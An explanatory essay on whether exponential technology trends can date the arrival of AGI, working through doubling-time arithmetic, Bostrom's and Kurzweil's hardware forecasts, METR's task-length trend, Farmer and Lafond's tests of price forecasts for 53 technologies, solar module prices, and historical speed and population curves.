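# Do exponential technology trends predict when AGI will arrive, or only that it will?

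## What it takes to turn a trend into a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Forecasts of when it will exist often start from an exponential trend, in which a quantity has multiplied by about the same factor every year for a long time. The quantity is usually computing power, measured as either the speed of the fastest machines or the speed that a dollar buys. More recently, forecasters have also used measures of what AI systems can do. The simplest version of the argument is that computing power doubles every eighteen months, so AGI will arrive in year X.

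People draw three conclusions from that sentence. A *dated claim* is that AGI will arrive in or by a stated year. An *arrival claim* is that AGI will probably arrive, with no year given. An *inevitability claim* is that AGI must follow once computing power passes some level.

The same person can make more than one of these claims. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the inventor Ray Kurzweil has repeatedly claimed that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human being can. He also holds that an exponential trend in technological progress makes what he calls the Singularity, a merger of human and machine intelligence by 2045, "not just likely but inevitable". A single remark can also combine a date, a claim of necessity and a condition that the trend continues. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes Dario Amodei,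 the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying in January 2026 that if the exponential continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI surpasses humans at essentially everything.

### The date rule

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) defines exponential growth as multiplication by a constant factor in each unit of time, whereas linear growth adds a constant amount. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. On an ordinary graph, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by ten, it is a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

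Real trends seldom have a constant doubling time. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers on a logarithmic scale and got a line that bent upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. An estimate of the doubling time can therefore depend on the period used to measure it.

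To get a date, a forecaster extends the straight line until it reaches the height at which the event is supposed to happen (the threshold) and reads off the year underneath. As a formula:

years to the event = log(threshold / present level) / log(yearly growth factor)

It is often easier to count doublings. If a quantity doubles every year and the threshold is 1,000 times today's level, the quantity will reach it in just under ten doublings, or about ten years. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 times today's level, the wait is 6.6 to 20 years, so a ten-thousandfold range in the threshold becomes only a threefold range in the wait. If the threshold is known to be 1,000 times today's level but the doubling time could be anywhere from 9 to 15 months, the wait is 7.5 to 12.5 years. The table gives the wait in years when both the threshold and the doubling time are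 uncertain.

| Doubling time | Threshold 100× | Threshold 1,000× | Threshold 1,000,000× | Spread from 100× to 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| 9 months | 5.0 | 7.5 | 14.9 | 10.0 |
| 12 months | 6.6 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 13.3 |
| 15 months | 8.3 | 12.5 | 24.9 | 16.6 |
| 24 months | 13.3 | 19.9 | 39.9 | 26.6 |

The last column shows why forecasters like steep trends. The doubt about the threshold is the same in every row, yet the spread of dates falls from almost 27 years to a little over four. A tenfold error in the threshold always costs 3.3 doublings, and on a steep trend 3.3 doublings do not take long. Errors in the growth rate behave differently. A doubling time that is 25% too short makes the forecast wait 25% too short or thereabouts, so the damage in years grows with the distance to the threshold. (Quantities also wander around their trends at random,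 which widens every range in the table.)

Forecasters have relied on this property for decades. Kurzweil wrote that errors of whole orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity would shift his dates by relatively few years. Grace (2015), comparing estimates of the same kind, treated a tenfold difference in computing power per dollar as equivalent to about four years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, applied the reasoning to AI performance. METR measured the length of task that AI agents can complete, based on how long the task takes a human expert, and found that this length doubled about every seven months. It pointed out that even a tenfold error in its measurements would move the arrival of a given capability by only around two years. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take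 23 months at that rate. By October 2026, 80,000 Hours was giving the doubling time since 2024 as four months, and at that pace the same error would shift the date by 13 months.

The 80,000 Hours article also contains a dated forecast to which the rule applies. It puts the yearly revenue of frontier AI at around $100 billion and suggests that systems earning $10 trillion would probably be close to AGI. Revenue would have to grow 100-fold, which would take 4.2 years at threefold growth a year, the slower rate in the article, or 2.7 years at the 5.5-fold rate it reports for 2026. But a footnote calls the $10 trillion an order-of-magnitude guess, with $1 trillion seeming too low and $100 trillion too high. If those two figures are the limits, the wait is 2.1 to 6.3 years at the slower rate and 1.4 to 4.1 at the faster one. These ranges are narrow for such a loose guess only because the assumed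 growth is so fast.

The rule also helps check one-sentence arguments. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) summarised Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* as arguing that computing power is the only obstacle to genuine AI, that a $1,000 computer needs about a billion times more of it to equal a human brain, and that current doubling trends should close the gap in about 20 years. A billionfold increase takes about thirty doublings, so doing it in 20 years requires one every eight months. At the yearly doubling Kurzweil had reported four years earlier, it would take 30 years. The 20-year figure therefore assumes that the doubling time will keep shrinking, which Kurzweil believed but the summary leaves out.

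### What a dated claim needs besides arithmetic

A trend gives the correct year for AGI only if three conditions hold. AGI must have a threshold on the same scale as the trend, so a trend in operations per second needs a requirement in operations per second. The trend must last until it reaches that threshold. Everything else AGI requires must be in place by then.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set out a forecast in which all of this can be inspected. He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. For the threshold he took the processing power of the human brain and gave it two values. The roboticist Hans Moravec had worked out how much computation it takes to do what the retina does and scaled that up to the whole brain, which gave 10^14. Counting neurons, connections and signals directly,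 with no allowance for redundancy, gave 10^17. For the growth rate he used Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips, with a doubling time of 12 or 18 months. He concluded that supercomputers would reach the lower value between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. (The bare rule gives dates up to about two years earlier.)

He thought Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the following fifteen years, or after about 2012. Both of his dates for the higher threshold are later than that. He wrote that doubling might well continue beyond about 2012, but that one could no longer use Moore's law to argue that it would.

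This matters more than the table suggests, because the table assumes a constant growth rate. Suppose that in the earlier example, with yearly doubling and a threshold of 1,000 times, the doubling time lengthens to three years after the first five years. The wait is then about 20 years instead of 10. For a threshold of 1,000,000 times, it is about 50 instead of 20. The full spread of waits grows from 13 years to 40. Uncertainty about the threshold adds few years to the forecast only while growth stays fast, and a higher threshold is more likely to be reached after growth has slowed. 80,000 Hours expects such a slowdown. It argues that limits on chip manufacture could cut growth in the computing power available for training AI from the recent three- to fivefold a year to around 50% a year at some point after 2028. A tenfold increase takes 5.7 years at 50% a year, compared with 1.7 years at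 fourfold growth.

Bostrom's trend lasted at least as far as his lower threshold. In an October 2005 postscript, he wrote that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, passing Moravec's estimate within the years Bostrom had given. He also noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

Strictly speaking, this did not refute him. He had forecast hardware, and had written that superintelligence would also need software, which he hoped to get by learning how the brain works. He offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years for that. Because superintelligence needed both, it could arrive no earlier than the later of the two dates, and only the hardware date was based on an exponential trend. Kurzweil's 2001 essay likewise calls sufficient hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" and discusses software at length, so the Washington Monthly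 summary, which presents computing power as the only obstacle, simplifies his argument.

Ten years after Blue Gene/L, the hardware was also cheap. Grace calculated that computation on the scale of Moravec's estimate cost about $3 an hour. She wrote that "we would already be in the robot revolution" if the estimate was right, her conversions were correct and hardware mattered a lot more than software. That revolution had not happened, so at least one of those assumptions was false, but we can't tell which from the missed date alone. Someone who trusts the brain estimate will blame software, while someone who thinks hardware matters more will raise the estimate, perhaps to 10^17, and get a later date from the same trend.

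### What an arrival claim can survive

Much of this uncertainty affects the date of AGI's arrival but not whether it arrives. Suppose the threshold in the worked example is 1,000,000 times today's level instead of 1,000, and the doubling time is two years instead of one. The wait is then 40 years, not 10. The forecast was useless for predicting the date, but the quantity still reaches the threshold, so a forecast only that AGI would probably arrive at some time was right.

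The claim that AGI will arrive at all depends on weaker conditions than a date does. Growth may slow, as long as it does not level off for good below the threshold. The threshold may be far higher than anyone thought, as long as it is finite, and other requirements may take decades, as long as people eventually meet them. Because the claim allows for these delays, no particular year without AGI can refute it, which makes it harder to test than a date. Bostrom's position in 2008 shows how much confidence in a date can differ from belief in eventual arrival. He still thought the case for superintelligence by 2033 worth taking seriously, but he put the probability below 50%.

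One kind of error does reach the arrival claim, and waiting does not cure it. Perhaps no level on the scale suffices: computing power could grow without limit and AGI would still not result, because what is missing is not computing power. Say a forecaster gives this a probability of 10%. Then

probability of arrival by year t = 0.9 × (probability that the quantity has passed the threshold by year t, if there is one)

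The second factor is at most 1, so the product never exceeds 90%, however far off t is. If the level doubles every year and the forecaster spreads the remaining 90% evenly on a logarithmic scale between 100 and 1,000,000 times today's level, the probability of arrival is about 23% after 10 years, 45% after 13 and 90% from year 20 onward.

If 13 years pass, the trend holds and there is no AGI, the forecaster has eliminated the lower half of the possible thresholds. The probability that no level suffices also rises, from 10% to about 18% (0.10 out of the remaining 0.55), so the probability that AGI ever arrives is now at most 82%. After 20 such years, the same arithmetic would give a 100% probability that no level suffices, although a real forecaster would more likely decide that the range of thresholds had been too narrow. The trend doesn't help the forecaster choose between these two conclusions.

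In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson considered a related possibility, that AGI is impossible. Rather than extrapolating a curve to a threshold, he treated each year of research, or each proportional increase in researchers or computing power, as a trial that might have produced AGI, and asked what the failures since 1956 imply. He gave impossibility an initial weight of 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his most cautious one, and acknowledged that he set these weights by intuition. Allowing for impossibility lowered his probability of AGI by 2036 only slightly. This fits the formula, because taking a tenth off a small near-term probability changes it little, though the deduction grows as the probability rises in the long run. Impossibility is also a stronger claim than the one above, because it rules out every route to AGI. If no amount of computing power suffices,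 AGI might still come from some discovery that has little to do with computing power, so the 90% ceiling applies only to arrival through more computing power.

### Why AGI is an awkward threshold

Some events can be defined by a numerical threshold, but AGI has no agreed definition, and the definitions in use differ enough to change the predicted date. Davidson defines it as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. *The case for AGI by 2030*, an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours article, describes AGI roughly as systems that match human performance at most knowledge work. The October 2026 version requires a system that does almost all cognitive tasks *better* than humans, but its later discussion of revenue requires only one that can do most remote work. Kurzweil's prediction for 2029, that AI will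 do everything any human can, would, taken literally, include physical work such as plumbing.

Small differences in how forecasters define AGI can move their dates by years. Davidson's definition, for example, includes a condition on cost. If the first system able to do the work cost 1,000 times as much as the people it replaced, and the price of computation halved every year, AGI would arrive ten years later under his definition than under one without that condition. Two forecasters who name different years may therefore expect the same machines.

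Even with an agreed definition of AGI, a forecaster would have to place it on a scale that somebody measures. For computing power, the usual stand-in is the human brain, but estimates of the brain's capacity vary widely. Bostrom's range spans a factor of 1,000. In his 2005 postscript, he added a figure from the Blue Brain project, an attempt to simulate brain tissue in fine biological detail, which implied about 2 × 10^19 operations per second for a whole brain. That is 200,000 times Moravec's figure. Computing power would take almost 18 years to grow by that factor if it doubled every 12 months, and 26 years if it doubled every 18 months. Even a perfect estimate of the brain's speed would not settle whether a machine that fast would be an AGI, because that also depends on its software.

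Scales of AI performance look more promising, since they at least measure what systems can do. METR forecast only that, if the trend continued to the end of the decade, AI systems would be able to carry out month-long projects by themselves, which is a definite point on its scale. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* says people have widely misinterpreted the results as confirming a claim about AGI, a different threshold that METR had not placed on the scale and that may have no place there. In the online discussion of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a commenter who writes as one of the paper's authors mentions that the paper has a paragraph on how AGI will have an infinite horizon length, since a system as capable as a human should not fail merely because a task is long. If the threshold is infinite, the date rule gives no date, because a quantity that doubles at a fixed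 interval is still finite in every year. To get a date for AGI from this scale, a forecaster has to choose a finite task length that is good enough or assume that growth is faster than exponential.

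## How well price trends in 53 technologies predicted themselves

Real prices fluctuate, while the date rule assumes smooth growth, so a forecaster needs to know how quickly errors build up. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured this for falling prices. They collected yearly cost or price records for 66 products, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polyester fibre and beer, and kept the 53 that had become cheaper by a statistically significant amount. From past dates in each record, they forecast later costs using only the preceding years' data, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

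### Cost as a random walk

Their model uses the natural logarithm of cost, because a constant percentage fall is then a constant step downwards. Each year

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative when a product is getting cheaper. The noise averages zero and has standard deviation K. For solar modules (the panels themselves, without installation), μ was −0.10 and K was 0.15. A fall of 0.10 in the logarithm means the price falls by just under 10%. In about two years out of three, the price change is between a 22% fall and a 5% rise.

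This is a random walk with drift. Each step starts from the current price, so a shock changes the price permanently and later shocks add to it. Forecasters more often fit Moore's law with a regression line, which treats each year's noise as a separate departure from a fixed line. Suppose the price is 20% above its trend this year. A forecaster using the regression line expects it to be back on trend next year, whereas one using the random walk makes every later forecast 20% higher. If the price falls 10% a year, the higher forecasts delay the expected date of reaching any given price by almost two years. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

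It also gives a formula for how wrong to expect a forecast to be. If the forecaster estimates μ and K from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, then

average of (error / K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The error is in log cost, and K is the estimated noise. In the last bracket, the τ term comes from future shocks, which more past data can't remove. The τ²/m term comes from getting the drift slightly wrong. That error accumulates with each year of the forecast, so this term grows faster with the horizon, but it shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate K as well, and matters only when m is small.

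For a technology with prices as noisy as those of solar modules, a ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 3.2 if it is based on five yearly price changes, and by a factor of 1.75 if it is based on 33.

The formula assumes that one year's shock has no bearing on the next, but in most of the records a year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another one. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the following year. This correction for autocorrelation replaces (τ + τ²/m) in the formula with

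[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 follow-up by Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, gives a simpler approximation for long records and long horizons that multiplies the squared error by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). At θ = 0.63, the value Farmer and Lafond settled on, this makes the squared error 1.9 times as large and the typical error about 38% larger.

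### The test on past data

For the main test, Farmer and Lafond used only six years of data (five yearly changes) at a time to forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts, which are far from independent because those from neighbouring years share most of their data. To account for this overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated many artificial datasets with the same structure and checked whether the real errors resembled the simulated ones.

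The forecast errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond then divided each error by the technology's own K and by the growth expected for its horizon. Their main result is that the errors for all the technologies then fell close to a single bell-shaped curve (a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal one). A forecaster with one short record for solar modules can therefore use the records of transistors and polyester to judge how far to trust it.

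The match is partly a result of fitting, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to reproduce the size of the errors. Averaging the θ of the individual records gave 0.25, which their test of the error distribution rejected. With no autocorrelation, the predicted squared errors were about half the real ones. Still, a single value of θ had to match the errors at 20 horizons. The errors also fell about as expected when they used longer stretches of data, up to 16 yearly changes.

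Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at longer horizons. Up to 11 years ahead, the difference could easily have been chance. Beyond that, there was some evidence of a real bias, although few of the records are long enough to test it. Dates forecast by extending a trend over two decades are probably a little too early.

Farmer and Lafond found that one can say in advance how inaccurate extrapolated prices will be, not that the extrapolations are accurate. A ten-year forecast could be wrong by a factor of three and still count in the method's favour, if the method had predicted errors of that size.

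### From a price to a date

Farmer and Lafond forecast the price at a given date. Predicting when something will happen instead requires forecasting the date at which the price first reaches a given level, known as the hitting time, which can be derived from the same random walk.

Let b be the distance to the level in logarithms, so that b = 0.69 for a halving and 2.30 for a tenfold fall. From here on, let μ be the speed of the fall, a positive number. Suppose the price first reaches the level after T years. On average the drift has covered μ × T of the distance by then and the shocks have contributed nothing, so the average of μ × T must equal b, and

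mean wait = b/μ

In any single case the shocks do contribute something, namely b − μT. Each year adds K² to their average squared size, so over the whole wait it comes to K² × b/μ. Since b is fixed, all the variation in b − μT comes from T. This means that μ² times the variance of T equals K² × b/μ, and therefore

standard deviation of the wait = K√(b/μ³)

These formulas ignore autocorrelation and the small amount by which a yearly step overshoots the level. If a price falls 10% a year and K = 0.15, it takes 6.9 ± 4.0 years to halve and 23 ± 7 years to fall tenfold. The table applies the formulas to a few of Farmer and Lafond's technologies. They round the drifts to two decimals, so the waits for the slow technologies are approximate.

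| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | K | Years to a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 2.7 ± 1.6 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4.6 ± 1.0 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 23 ± 7 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 115 ± 43 |
| Milk | 0.02 | 0.02 | 115 ± 11 |

Fast trends again give the narrowest ranges in years, but they are also noisier, which removes part of that advantage. Across the 53 technologies, K, the measure of noise, was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly fall in log cost. Relative to the length of the wait, the predicted date is much less certain for DNA sequencing than for milk.

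All these ranges are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the drift, μ. An estimate of μ from 33 yearly changes with K = 0.15 has a standard error of 0.026. A tenfold fall takes 31 years if the true yearly fall is 0.074 and 18 years if it is 0.126, which are one standard error below and above the estimate of 0.10. Including this uncertainty widens the range for a halving from ±4.0 to about ±4.3 years, and for a tenfold fall from ±7 to about ±9 years. Autocorrelation at θ = 0.63 widens the ranges again, to about ±6 years for a halving in the price of solar modules and ±13 years for a tenfold fall, even if the trend never breaks.

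### Solar modules since 2013

Farmer and Lafond published a forecast for solar module prices that we can now check. Starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013, their formula gives a 2026 median of about $0.22 in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about $0.04 to $1.25.

In mid-November 2026, the benchmark export price for a common type of Chinese module was $0.106 per watt, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). Buyers in Europe were paying about $0.128 in September, according to PV Tech's *European PV module prices inch downwards in September* (2026). Both figures are in current dollars and would be lower in 2013 dollars. The Chinese price, for example, would be under $0.08 if prices in general had risen by 40% since 2013. Neither figure is quite the price that Farmer and Lafond tracked. Long price series also combine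 different measures. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources and switches in 2010 to a benchmark for modules sold in Europe. On any of these measures, the price is within the forecast range and well below the median. Before adjusting for inflation, the price fell from $0.82 to $0.106, an average of about 15% a year, compared with 10% in the forecast.

The error looks larger when expressed as a date. At a decline of 10% a year, the price should have reached $0.106 after about 20 years, around 2033 or 2034. Prices had already fallen to $0.07 to $0.09 by 2024 or 2025, according to *The factors shaping Chinese module prices* (Shaw, 2026), so the predicted date was eight to ten years too late. That is within the ±12 years that the hitting-time formula gives for this distance after the same two corrections, but a policy built around 2033 would have been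 badly timed.

One technology landing inside a range from $0.04 to $1.25 is a weak test, and price is an imperfect measure of technical progress. Shaw describes the 2024–25 prices as below cost. They later partly recovered, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (January 2026), as the end of Chinese export rebates and more expensive solar cells pushed them up. A price shock caused by selling at a loss may well fade, as in the regression model, but one caused by a better manufacturing process should last.

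### Technologies without a trend

Farmer and Lafond open with a comparison showing that technologies do not always get cheaper. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. Over the past 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three, and it is statistically indistinguishable from a random walk with no upward or downward drift. Electricity from nuclear power, which entered commercial use at about the same time as the first solar cells, became two or three times more expensive. A forecaster in the late 1950s who knew only that solar and nuclear power were new energy technologies would have had little reason to expect such different price paths. American experts kept underestimating the cost of nuclear power by a factor of about three for decades.

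Farmer and Lafond selected the 53 technologies for having a downward trend, and said they did so because they wanted to study technologies that were improving. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear power and crude oil, that showed no significant fall. They judged significance on the whole of each record, including the years they then treated as unknown when testing forecasts. Someone forecasting the cost of nuclear power early in its history could not have excluded it for failing to improve later.

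The original 66 technologies were not a representative sample. Farmer and Lafond took what they could find in the literature, and people tend to publish cost curves for products whose costs have fallen. About three-quarters of the final 53 are chemicals, and many of those records come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Lafond and colleagues, who used 51 technologies from nearly the same collection, warn that it probably has "a strong sample bias".

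The finding about how errors grow might also hold for the excluded technologies, because the forecasting method does not assume that prices fall. It estimates the drift from recent years, and could estimate a drift of zero for coal. But nobody can tell from a test that left those technologies out. Farmer and Lafond got similar results after removing half of the technologies at random, but the remaining half had passed the same filter. The 53 technologies also can't be used to estimate how often a new technology gets a lasting downward trend. Even in the original collection, one in five had no such trend, and a less selective collection would presumably contain more of them.

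### From cheap modules to solar power

People care about the price of solar modules mainly because of what cheap modules are supposed to bring about. Farmer and Lafond's model can be used to estimate when one such event will happen, solar modules becoming cheaper than a rival. They imagined a competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose price had no trend. The two prices should cross after about 11 years, in 2024. The model can forecast this event without other information because it depends only on the two prices.

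The spread of solar power is different, and forecasters have got it wrong in both directions. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes scenarios for each energy source in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency’s World Energy Outlook* describes a well-known chart of the solar scenarios by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra. Each edition started from the latest, higher level of yearly installations and projected that they would stay near it. The 2018 baseline had them declining steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Instead they reached about 690 gigawatts in 2025, 15% more than in 2024, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions hit 690 GW in 2025* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses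 the episode to warn people who are sure that an exponential is about to flatten: it must flatten eventually, but not necessarily when the forecaster starts to find the growth excessive.

The IEA's mistake does not mean simple extrapolation was correct. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar energy production. Solar supplied about 0.22% of the world's primary energy and had grown 42.5% a year for three decades, while total energy use had grown 2.6% a year. If both rates continued, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. They called this only an extrapolation, gave no error range, and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to deviate systematically from an exponential.

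Solar has fallen behind Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation. The modules in place at the end of 2025 could supply about 12% of the world's electricity, which already exceeds the 11% that the IEA once gave for 2050 in a scenario with high use of renewables. But electricity is only about 40% of primary energy by Farmer and Lafond's figure, so 12% of electricity is roughly 5% of energy. Their extrapolation implies about 11% of energy for 2025, and solar would have to quadruple its share in two years to reach 20% on time.

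It won't, because installations are now falling. pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counted 655 gigawatts in 2025 (less than the figure above) and had once expected 753 in 2026. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that the firm had cut its 2026 forecast to 556 by the end of November. Joule Post attributes the fall to a Chinese policy change that makes developers sell their power in competitive auctions instead of receiving fixed payments, and to a glut of midday electricity that has spread from Asia to Brazil and much of Europe. Neither cause involves modules becoming more expensive to make.

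The fall in solar additions forecast for 2026 does not show that the IEA's older scenarios were right. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) reports that GlobalData's analysts expect growth to resume in 2027. By their count, additions last fell in 2018, when the IEA's baseline projected that installations would decline until 2035.

Production may also feed back into price. On an experience curve, costs fall by a constant percentage each time the total ever produced doubles. Lafond and colleagues estimated this at 23% per doubling for solar modules. They found that experience curves forecast only slightly better than time alone, even when given the true future production figures. Because production had mostly grown exponentially, the total produced also grew at an almost constant rate, which makes it hard to tell from past data whether costs fell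 with production or simply with time.

The time trend and the experience curve give different forecasts when growth in production slows. Lafond and colleagues estimated that solar module prices had been falling by about 11% a year. If solar capacity grows from 2.96 to about 3.5 terawatts in 2026, as BloombergNEF's forecast implies, and installations are a fair guide to production, the experience curve predicts a fall of only about 6%. Which forecast is better depends on whether production causes costs to fall, and Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this. A trend can therefore fit decades of data without showing what would slow it down.

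The price forecast for solar modules was reasonably accurate, if anything too cautious, but the extrapolated date for solar power supplying a fifth of the world's energy will be wrong. The second forecast also depended on buyers, power grids and government policy keeping up. Forecasts of AGI from the price of computing likewise depend on more than price. Farmer and Lafond's records for transistors and memory chips are good evidence that one can forecast the price of computing hardware with known error bars. But all 6,391 of their forecasts were of a product's later cost, and none were of anything that a low cost was supposed to make possible.

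## Speed records and world population: two curves that named a year

A trend in speed may once have predicted the date of an event to within months. In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), the American rocket engineer and science fiction writer G. Harry Stine wrote that in 1953 members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speeds of vehicles through history. By his account, they extended the curve and concluded that something would reach orbital velocity, the speed needed to circle the Earth without falling back, late in 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The Soviet announcement, which Air Force Magazine (2007) reprinted, gave the satellite's speed as about 8,000 metres per second, or some 18,000 mph.

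Stine then extended the same curve himself. He concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982".

### How good the first forecast was

Stine's account appears to be the only source for the 1953 forecast. He published it more than three years after Sputnik, and he was not a neutral witness, since the introduction to his essay describes him as a close associate of a former chief of the same Air Force office. The lack of other accounts doesn't prove much either way, because American interest in space before 1954 is obscure even to specialists, according to a declassified history from the NRO, the US spy-satellite agency.

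If the officers did make the forecast, the curve may not deserve all the credit. Stine writes that they drew it to persuade the Air Force to get moving, so they presumably already thought space flight was near. The timing of the first satellites also had a cause unrelated to speed. Scientists had planned the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme of measurements, for 1957–58, 25 years after its predecessor and at a sunspot maximum. In July 1955, as NASA's *Vanguard* recounts, the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite as its contribution. Sputnik went up during the same programme. The forecast may also be known only because of a selection effect, since people retell forecasts that came true, and nobody knows how many other curves the Air Force drew that gave the wrong year.

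Still, experts who relied on judgement did badly. Shortly after Sputnik, I. M. Levitt, the director of the Fels Planetarium, predicted a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon in about 2000. Stine guessed at the time that a person would reach orbit in 1967. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969. Anyone who had watched these forecasts fail had some reason to trust a steep curve over expert judgement.

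### A curve made of other curves

Stine's data begin with a person walking at 4 mph and running at 10. A horse reaches 30 mph, sailing ships reach about 40 by 1800, and trains go from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 in 1905. Aeroplanes start at 30 mph in 1903, slower than the trains of the day, pass the speed of sound in 1947, and are followed by rockets.

As Stine noted, each kind of vehicle got faster quickly and then levelled off near its practical limit, so its speed record roughly follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The combined curve kept steepening only because a new kind of vehicle overtook the old one each time. Extending it therefore assumes that somebody will invent the next vehicle soon enough. A series of inventions like this can continue for a long time. In Kurzweil's plot, computing speed per dollar kept rising for a century, from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to chips.

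In 1953 the next vehicle already existed. Germany had fired V-2 rockets during the war, and engineers knew that a larger rocket could reach orbital velocity. In 1961 Stine knew of nothing that could succeed the rocket. He admitted that he had "no idea how we are going to achieve near-infinite speed", but argued from the curve that a major scientific breakthrough must be on its way. People in 1953 had a known machine as a reason to extend the curve, whereas Stine's only reason to expect a new machine was the extended curve itself.

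Physics rules the machine out because, as Broderick (1997) points out in *STINE*, nothing material can travel faster than light, and even getting close to that speed would take an enormous amount of energy. Stine answered the energy problem with another curve, on which, by 1981, a single person would control as much energy as the Sun produces. On his other curves, people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and a computer might have as many circuits as the human brain by 1970. Broderick dismisses all this as "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". That seems right, but the Air Force's curve linked the same trajectories and, if Stine's story is true, gave the right year for Sputnik.

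The speed of light did not stop the speed record, however, because crewed vehicles have never exceeded about one 27,000th of it. The crew of Apollo 10 set the record in 1969 on the way back from the Moon, and by NASA's figures it still stands 57 years later. NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* (2026) reports that Artemis II, which flew around the Moon in April 2026, returned at 24,664 mph, 130 mph short of Apollo 10. (Its pilot said that the onboard screens had shown 29,839 mph and that NASA might revise its number.) The two official speeds are similar because a capsule falling back from the Moon gets nearly all its speed from the Earth's gravity. Going much faster requires either a more distant destination or burning a lot of fuel just to gain speed.

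The official speed record for jet aircraft, 2,193 mph, has stood for 50 years, since an American SR-71 reconnaissance plane set it in July 1976. Here too engineers could have gone further, but passengers were not willing to pay for the extra speed. Broderick mentions a 1973 forecast that by the late 1980s hypersonic airliners would reach anywhere on Earth in under forty minutes, and calls them feasible but impossibly expensive.

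The highest speed at which anyone had travelled rose about 140-fold between the 128 mph train of 1905 and Gagarin's flight in 1961, but only 1.4-fold in the 65 years since. Stine's graph showed no sign of this slowdown. It was as smooth in 1961 as it had been in 1953, and if anything it had made one more successful prediction. To judge that orbital velocity in 1957 was plausible but infinite speed in 1982 was not, a reader needed knowledge that wasn't on the graph, about rockets, relativity and what governments and passengers would pay for.

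### A formula with a built-in date

Population was another of Stine's curves, and he expected the Earth to run out of room early in the twenty-first century. A few months earlier, three researchers at the University of Illinois had been more exact. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science* in November 1960. They argued that other species compete for limited resources, so crowding slows their growth, whereas people communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might therefore be better at overcoming its environment, and grow faster per head. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula, where N is the number of people and t the year:

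N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population it predicts approaches infinity. The estimated standard error of that date was 5.5 years.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) says the choice of 13 November was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) points out that he and his two coauthors did not expect infinitely many people. They were describing what would happen if growth went on as it had for two thousand years, and they wanted governments to consider controlling it. But the paper was not only satire, because they also claimed "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up for at least three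 more generations.

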